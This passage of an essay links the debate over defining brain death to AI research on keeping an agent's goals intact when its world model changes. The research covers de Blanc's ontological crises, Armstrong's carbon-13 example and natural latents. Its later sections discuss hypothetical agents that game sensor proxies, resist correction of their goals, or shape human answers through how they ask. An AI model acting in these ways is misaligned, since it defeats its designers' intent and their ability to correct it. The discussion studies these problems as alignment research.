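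The history of brain death may also have depended on the order in which doctors encountered cases. The first patients they studied usually died within days, so it was natural to regard the ventilator as briefly delaying the decay of a corpse. If doctors had first met a boy who grew from infancy to adolescence in this state, they might have called him profoundly disabled and asked separately whether to keep treating him. Shewmon published his review seventeen years after the Act, and no state withdrew the Act because of his findings. By then, hospitals and transplant programmes depended on the law, which gave people another reason to keep it.

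Investigation showed that a heart can beat without a working brain, and that patients carefully diagnosed with brain death almost never show any sign of recovery. It also showed that some of their bodies can survive for years, which disproved the belief that they must quickly fail. These findings did not settle whether to call the patients dead. People chose to do so mainly because they wanted to end futile treatment and to transplant organs lawfully.

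They could have pursued the same purposes without choosing a single line between life and death. In 1993 Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody proposed asking separately when doctors may stop treatment, when surgeons may take organs, and when an undertaker may begin work. Each question gets its own answer, and nobody has to say when the patient died. This resembles Boyd's advice to describe how a borderline case is like and unlike the typical ones. But many other rules, including those on inheritance and murder, depend on a single moment of death. Thumma and colleagues mention a British judgment of 1981 on two murder cases in which the defendants questioned whether their victims had died. A jury has to decide whether the victim died, and a description of the victim's remaining functions would not settle that.

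Using the single word "death" can also mislead people about what doctors are doing. The New Yorker (2001) describes a mother who could not understand why, if her son's heart stopped, doctors could not put him back on a respirator. In fact, surgeons leave the ventilator running until they remove the organs. Her inferences are sound for nearly all other deaths, but not for this one.

### The attempt to revise the Act

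By 2021, when the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to revise the Act, the tests doctors used no longer quite matched what the law required. Doctors test for coma, missing brainstem reflexes and the inability to breathe. In some patients who meet these criteria, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, still releases hormones that control the body's water balance. The philosopher Michael Nair-Collins argued that the law therefore requires doctors to test for hormones, but according to Scientific American, no country does.

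The committee could have closed this gap by changing the tests or the law. Under one option in its 2023 draft, a person would be dead if they were permanently comatose and had permanently lost spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. Lewis favoured this approach because it would match the law to medical practice. The NCBC and USCCB (2023), a Catholic bioethics centre and the American bishops' conference, objected that it would replace death of the whole brain with death of part of it. Both sides agreed about which functions the tests detect but not about whether the remaining ones matter.

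The Uniform Law Commission suspended the work in the autumn of 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a later commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that the evidence of long survival had caused disagreements that the commissioners could not resolve. Thumma and colleagues, who led the committee, wrote more cautiously that a widely acceptable definition would need more discussion. They also pointed out that revising an existing law raises different difficulties from writing a new one. People could agree on a criterion in 1981 partly because they shared a mistaken belief about biology, and no other shared belief has replaced it. The commission's *Drafting Committees* page still lists the committee, but the 1981 wording remains the basis of American law.

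Other countries define death differently. India's 1994 law counts the irreversible loss of all brainstem functions as death, as *Brain Stem Death* (Debroy, 2026) explains in discussing new national guidelines for certifying such deaths. A patient with a destroyed brainstem and some remaining activity higher in the brain could therefore be dead under Indian law and alive under the American Act.

### Restarting the circulation of the dead

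The committee also had to consider whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible", according to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022). A loss is irreversible if nobody could undo it, and permanent if it will not undo itself and nobody will try to undo it. Doctors could sometimes restart a donor's heart that has been still for five minutes after they withdrew treatment, so the loss may be permanent without being irreversible. If "permanent" were the standard, one patient could be alive because a team is about to revive her while another in exactly the same physical state is dead because nobody will try, and no inner structure could account for this difference.

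Normothermic regional perfusion, a newer way of recovering organs, has made the distinction urgent. Surgeons wait until a donor's circulation has stopped and doctors have declared death, then block the blood vessels to the brain and pump blood through the other organs, which keeps them in better condition. The heart may start beating again in the donor's chest. Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) reports the American College of Physicians' objection that restoring circulation shows that doctors were wrong to declare its loss irreversible. The College accepted that the donor would still be dead by the brain criterion, but said this was because of what the surgeons had done.

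The two criteria in the Act once applied to different patients, but here they conflict over the same one. Someone who thinks circulation matters only because the brain needs it can say that the donor stays dead as long as no blood reaches the brain. Canadian doctors took a similar view in their 2023 guideline, which defines death as the permanent end of brain function. Someone who thinks circulation matters in its own right will agree with the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross that surgeons are taking organs from people who are no longer dead.

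Some of the dispute is about facts. The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan told NPR (*An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, 2026) that teams had seen signs of life when blood got back into a donor's brain. In response, on 6 November 2026 the American transplant network approved its first national policy on the procedure, to take effect on 6 December. Surgeons will have to open the blocked vessels as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away before it reaches the brain. If this works, it will prevent a harm that both sides fear. It cannot show whether a donor whose heart is beating again is dead, and the bioethicist Matthew DeCamp complained that the network had adopted the policy before anyone had resolved that question.

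Families are now also contesting the brain criterion before testing takes place. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*, reports that the parents of a two-year-old girl sued a hospital to stop it from testing whether she was brain dead. A state legislator who supported them said the science was not settled. Tests could show whether the girl's brain was likely to recover, which is the sort of question science can settle. But under Texas law the result could also allow the hospital to withdraw treatment, so the parents had a reason to refuse the test even if they trusted it completely.

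## Carrying values into a new model of the world, 2011 to 2026

Doctors, judges and legislators have argued for more than fifty years about how "death" applies to patients on ventilators, postponing some decisions and revising others. A computer program with a fixed goal cannot postpone or revise decisions unless its designers plan for it. Some artificial intelligence researchers have therefore tried to work out how a goal should carry over when a program's model of the world changes. They call such a program an agent because it chooses actions to achieve its goal. Its world model is the set of entities, properties and laws it uses to represent the world.

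In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) described an agent that keeps a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's model comes from classical physics, so its goal concerns how atoms move. It then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The goal no longer determines which states are better. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and thought the agent must resolve it before it can make plans.

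Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the agent will still have whichever theory of physics it accepts. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it. An agent whose goal is a reading of 20°C could succeed by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold.

### Translating an old goal

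De Blanc's method is to translate each new state back into the old model and look up its value there. Suppose U gives a value to every old state. A map φ takes each new state n to an old state, or to several old states with different weights. The value of n is then:

V(n) = the sum, over all old states o, of φ(o given n) × U(o)

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc considered simple models with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to other states with certain probabilities and each state produces certain sensor readings. He wanted maps that let each model approximate the other's predictions. If one translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predicted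 sensor readings should match. De Blanc had a program search for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its old model has four squares, and it learns that there are really five. The best map from ten runs matched each end square, and each square next to an end, with its counterpart. It split the new middle square almost equally between the second and third old squares, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. This map gives the square at the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square a value of 0, as most people would expect.

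If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, a case de Blanc did not discuss, the same map would give the second of the five squares a value of 1 and the middle square a value of 0.503. An agent that treated 0.503 as a probability might look for evidence about whether the middle square is really the old second square. No such evidence exists, because the old model had only four squares. In Boyd's terms this looks like an indeterminate case, which calls for a different response from a case where the agent lacks information.

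De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt. It suits only small models that share the same sensors and actions, and his search sometimes stopped before finding the best map. The method also takes no account of why a designer chose the goal. If two designers gave their agents the same goal for different reasons, both agents would translate it in the same way, even if only one designer would approve of the result.

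### Diamonds and carbon-13

Later discussions often use the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. This goal looks precise because one can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what is inside them, so the agent's model treats carbon atoms as basic objects. Once the agent learns that atoms have nuclei, its model no longer contains any basic carbon atoms. If its goal counts only those, the agent assigns no value to real diamonds.

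The obvious repair is to count atoms with six protons in the nucleus. This follows the example of water, and it seems right, since nobody's reason for wanting diamonds was that their atoms were indivisible. It may still be hard to do. If the agent learned its new model from data, the model may have no parts labelled "carbon" or "proton", and the designers will need some way to find these things in it.

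Stuart Armstrong, who studies how artificial agents should extend human concepts, described a smaller change that causes a different problem. Carbon-13 has one more neutron than ordinary carbon-12. Suppose the only carbon an agent has encountered is carbon-12, and its training examples mark carbon-12 diamonds as good and everything else as bad, including other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements. The agent then obtains some carbon-13. It could value carbon-13 when it forms diamond, as it does carbon-12, or treat it like another element and never value it. Both policies fit every example. Armstrong concluded that the question of which policy to adopt has no answer unless someone adds an assumption.

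The six-proton rule would count carbon-13, but it is itself such an assumption, because all the agent's samples have six neutrons as well as six protons. This is Craver's problem about how much detail to include in describing a mechanism, and here too the answer depends on what people want. A jeweller has no reason to care about an extra neutron, but an engineer who uses diamond to cool electronics may, because diamond made almost entirely of carbon-12 conducts heat considerably better than natural diamond, which is about 1% carbon-13.

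Armstrong thought a richer goal would help. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, it can work out whether carbon-13 would make a worse ring. If it also values beauty, it has no reason to exclude carbon-13, but if it values purity, it may have one. Its designers may also have views about how it should extend its goals. He therefore doubted that any formula could solve the problem. He thought people had to work out how they would want an agent to behave and build that in.

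In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong said that a concept sometimes has one clear extension, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture of the two. He also placed visiting an unfamiliar place and discovering new physics on a single continuum. The ventilator supports the second claim, because it changed no law of nature but made the extension of "dead" less clear than nuclear physics made the extension of "carbon".

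### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) looked for concepts that are certain to survive a change of model. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as an unseen infection that a doctor uses to explain a rash and a fever. Two people can predict the same observations but explain them by different latents. Wentworth and Lorell asked when one person's latent must be translatable into the other's.

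Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once someone knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed tank. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two parts of the tank that are some distance apart. Someone can work out the temperature almost exactly from either X₁ or X₂. Once they know the temperature, either state gives them almost no further information about the other.

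Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

In the first direction of the proof, Alice's latent is natural, so anyone can work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. It is therefore information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Bob's latent must contain it because his latent accounts for everything they share. The converse assumes that Alice's latent follows from any latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since someone who already knows X₁ cannot learn any more about it from X₂, so Alice's latent must follow from X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent must also follow from X₂, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

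If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names. Bob can also stand for a theory nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that scientists could judge whether their concepts are likely to survive by testing whether those concepts are natural latents. Boyd's historical condition allowed a cluster to survive great changes but provided no such test.

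### How much a few signs guarantee

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit. Suppose that Bob's latent misses the mediation condition by m bits, and that either observation alone leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most this much uncertainty about Alice's:

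m + 2r bits

They worked this out for a coin of unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. Since the tosses are independent for anyone who knows the bias, m is zero, and knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

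The clinic from the earlier example shows why the number of signs matters. Half of its patients have the disease, so before an examination there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a patient has it. After the nurse checks one sign, which is right 90% of the time, the uncertainty is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

After she checks all five, it is 0.043 bits on average.

The disease meets the mediation condition exactly, because the signs are otherwise independent. But if X₁ and X₂ are single signs, the theorem's upper limit on uncertainty is 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits, which is hardly better than knowing nothing. If the clinic discovers five more equally reliable signs in blood tests, and X₁ is the old group of five and X₂ is the new one, the limit falls to 2 × 0.043 = 0.086 bits.

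A physician from another tradition might predict all ten signs just as well and explain the connection between the two groups by an imbalance of fluids. The nurse could nearly always work out whether a patient has the disease from what the physician says about the patient's fluids. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations for this reason. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but two batches of 500 rolls will give nearly the same answer.

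At the second clinic, the five signs had unrelated causes, so the only natural latent has the same value for every patient and gives no information about any of them.

This account resembles Slater's cliquish stability, on which having some of the properties in a cluster makes the rest probable. Anyone who can work out the disease from one group of signs can also predict the other group. Neither account requires a mechanism. Temperature, for example, summarises how molecules are moving but is not a process that keeps them moving that way.

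The accounts differ in what else they require. Suppose scratching the rash often caused an infection that made the patient's fever worse. The rash and the fever would go together even more reliably, so the cluster would still be stable in Slater's sense. But among patients known to have the disease, those with a rash would be more likely to have a fever, so the disease alone would no longer meet the mediation condition. Slater, however, required the connections to hold under various suppositions about how things might have been, while a natural latent only has to fit one set of probabilities. A concept could therefore pass Wentworth and Lorell's test today and fail it after conditions change.

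### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only where both people make the same predictions about the two observations they have chosen, but they may disagree about everything else. An old theory and a new one may agree about slow bodies and disagree about fast ones, and a concept that is natural for slow bodies will then carry over to the new theory for those bodies. The theorem does not cover the clinic nurse and a doctor from the village where the disease was rare, because they would at first make different predictions, although they have the same disease in mind.

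The two people also need observations in common. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that a system with different senses can fail to form a concept that seems obvious to us. A system that cannot detect colour will not form the concept of blue, and the essay suggests that one could build a system to miss almost any concept this way. The theorem assumes shared observations, so this does not refute it, but it does limit what designers can expect from it. A program given only hospital bills and a nurse who has seen only patients may share too few observations for the theorem to apply.

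Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of translation, but the theorem does not address what anyone values. A country's wealth and its people's health might both be natural latents, and therefore translatable, but this gives no reason to care about one more than the other. A program also may not be able to learn what people value by watching them. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that if an agent does well in many altered versions of its situation, someone who knows its goal can infer its beliefs about cause and effect from its choices. Levine notes that if the goal is also unknown, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model. For example, a man who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, or he may like bread and believe that the shop is closed.

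The guarantee also fails when the properties in a cluster stop occurring together. Before ventilators, heartbeat and brain function were each a reliable sign of the other, so being alive came close to being a natural latent. Ventilators can keep a patient's heart beating after brain function has stopped. The errors in the theorem are averages, and there are so few of these patients that an average over all patients would barely change. A concept can therefore look almost perfectly natural overall and still give no guidance in the cases people argue about.

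An agent may also make rare cases common. If a hospital program's goal were to keep hearts beating, it would have a reason to put every dying patient on a ventilator. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss this problem, but it follows from using averages. A test of past records gives little evidence about situations that the agent will bring about.

### Whether human values are such a pattern

Some researchers hope that human values are a natural pattern, which a capable program would discover while learning about the world. They compare the phrase "human values" with the word "tree". Babies learn words like "tree" from a handful of examples, so Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies must already have picked out most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. People who grew up with no contact with the rest of humanity would presumably still have a word for trees if they lived among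 trees. Most people can also tell roughly what someone means by "human values" from a few examples, so these researchers think the phrase refers to a real pattern too.

Critics answer that even "tree" has unclear boundaries. People may disagree about whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag or a log without its bark is a tree, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. The pattern a program finds also depends on which features it compares and in how much detail. And people can have a word for something that doesn't exist. Children once learned "witch" from a few examples, which suggests that people shared an idea of witches, but not that there were any.

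A critic called Steiner raised the opposite worry, that there are too many natural patterns near what we call human values. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some patterns are more natural than others, because more of the efficient ways of learning about the world would lead to them and they are easier to locate in the resulting models. The essay makes this argument tentatively. Its guess is that the most natural pattern would be something like the minimum shared by different versions of the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves.

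A commenter objected that the system would then have learned something other than what we wanted. The reply was that pursuing this minimum would at least not threaten humanity's survival, but nobody gave an argument for this. The objection seems right, because the common core of several versions of a value may leave out something each version needs to be tolerable. For example, the common core of several religions' marriage rules might omit consent if one of the religions never required it.

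The evidence about well-being also gives little support to the hope. If 60% of outgoing people are cheerful, as in the earlier illustration of the correlations behind Bishop's network, knowing that someone is outgoing reduces the uncertainty about whether they are cheerful only from 1 bit to 0.971 bits. Many such properties together might reduce it much more, as the five signs do, but pairwise correlations cannot establish that a single latent variable lies behind them all.

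### Whether a correct concept decides every case

The dispute about acorns and logs is partly about what it takes to get a concept right. Defenders of natural patterns say that a cluster can be precise without having sharp edges. A surveyor can accurately map the height of every point on a mountain and still be unable to say where the mountain ends and the valley begins. Boyd said much the same about kinds.

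People who want guarantees about an agent's behaviour have a reason to resist this view, because if a concept has no true boundary, it is unclear what the agent would have to get right. One answer is that the agent's concept only has to be right about the cases it decides. Suppose an agent's task is to keep a diamond safe. If a thief takes the diamond apart atom by atom and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. The agent could answer the easy cases and some hard ones, and report that the rest are ambiguous. It could still succeed by choosing a plan that clearly keeps the diamond where it is.

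This answer is persuasive if such a plan exists and the agent can recognise ambiguous cases, but neither is certain. Suppose someone trains a program to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. The program may learn to sort by colour. It will then classify a white cat as a dog, and may do so without flagging the case as ambiguous.

### Following the mechanism and noticing when it fails

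Boyd's account suggests a way for an agent to handle a value concept when its model changes. Neither de Blanc nor Wentworth and Lorell cited Boyd, and he was writing about how people classify things, so the rules below are an inference from his theory. They apply only to concepts that are cluster kinds, and the evidence that even well-being is one is mixed.

The first rule is to follow the mechanism as long as it keeps the cluster together. Suppose people want less carbon dioxide in the air, and an agent tracks progress with detectors around the world. Because of how the detectors work, their readings normally fall when the gas does. If the agent surrounds the detectors with purified air, the readings will fall, but they don't count as success under this rule because the process that connected them to the atmosphere has stopped. If engineers replace the detectors with a different design that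 also responds to the gas, the agent should trust the new readings.

The second rule is to check whether the cluster still holds, which an agent can do by counting mixed cases, here patients with two or three of the five signs. They made up 8.1% of patients at the first clinic and 62.5% at the second. Suppose the agent examines twenty new patients and finds at least six mixed cases. This would happen about 0.4% of the time if conditions were still like those at the first clinic, and more than 99% of the time if they had become like those at the second. So twenty patients are usually enough to show that a cluster has broken up this badly.

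The count requires the agent to record each property separately. If it recorded only its verdict on each patient, it would miss the change, just as the program that sorts by colour does not detect that a white cat is unusual. A count also won't help with the first case of a new type. But an agent that records both heartbeat and brain function could detect that the first patient with one and not the other was unlike every earlier patient.

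### When two readings disagree

Once the properties in a cluster no longer occur together, past usage may allow several precisifications of the old word. The third rule is to keep all of them and compare the agent's options under each. If the agent picked just one, it would be deciding a question that its designers never considered.

Suppose that a town asks an agent to help a hundred lonely people make friends. Friends usually provide company and also care about each other. But some of the agent's options separate the two, so it considers two precisifications of "friend": someone who provides regular company, and someone who cares about the person. It expects these results:

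| Option | People who gain regular company | People who gain someone who cares about them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid visitors | 80 | 10 |
| Contact with old friends who live far away | 20 | 50 |
| Weekly shared meals | 60 | 40 |
| Leaflets about local clubs | 10 | 5 |

Paid visitors rank highest on the first precisification, and contact with old friends ranks highest on the second. The leaflets rank lowest on both, so the agent can reject them without knowing what "friend" really means.

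To choose among the other options, the agent might take a weighted average. If company has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the scores are:

- Paid visitors: 10 + 70w
- Contact with old friends: 50 − 30w
- Weekly shared meals: 40 + 20w

Visitors score highest if w is above 0.6, old friends if it is below 0.2, and meals if it is in between. So taking the average still leaves w to be chosen, and the way people used "friend" when company and care went together gives no reason to prefer one weight to another.

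A cautious agent could instead compare how far each option might fall short of the best one. Compared with the best option on each reading, visitors would give 40 fewer people someone who cares, and contact with old friends would give 60 fewer people regular company. The meals fall short by at most 20 people on either reading, so a cautious agent would choose them. This comparison is fair only because both columns count people. If one precisification measured pleasure and another measured achievement, the agent would also have to judge how much pleasure is worth a given amount of achievement.

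Caution also cannot mean doing nothing, since inaction has consequences. If a doctor leaves a patient on a ventilator while people argue about the word "dead", another patient who needs that bed may die. When every option is terrible under some interpretation of a concept, somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than caution.

### Asking people

The agent could ask its designers what they meant. This works well if they had a view but did not express it, as a jeweller could say at once that carbon-13 is fine. But sometimes the designers' own concept no longer gives an answer either. Armstrong distinguished these situations and thought that asking more questions would not be enough in the second. The designers' answer would then be a decision, like the one legislators made about brain death, and the agent should expect that others might decide differently or that the designers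 might change their minds.

The agent must also be able to find the people it is supposed to ask. If its instructions identify the designers as objects made of basic carbon atoms, and its new physics contains no such atoms, the crisis affects the instruction to ask as much as the original goal. Designers might reduce this risk by identifying themselves in several independent ways, such as by their appearance and by their role in writing the agent's program.

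An agent may also have a reason to avoid an answer that would change its goal. If it values carbon-13 diamonds, it will make fewer of them once it is told that they don't count. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that remove this reason. It defines a goal as corrigible, or open to correction, if the agent's best actions would be the same even if no update sent through designated channels could change the goal. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking those channels. It also gains nothing from the change in its goal that an answer would bring, so designers who want it to ask would have to give it another reason.

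The way an agent asks a question can influence the answer. Wilson's islanders called an aeroplane a bird or a house depending on where they first saw one. Similarly, people might count a paid visitor as a friend if the agent first described a visitor who had grown fond of a lonely man, but not if it first described one who left when the money ran out. An agent that chose which cases to present and in what order could partly decide what "friend" comes to mean. Its designers could test for this by having it present the same cases to different people in different orders. If the answers depended on the order, the designers would have little reason to treat any one set of answers as what people had meant all along.
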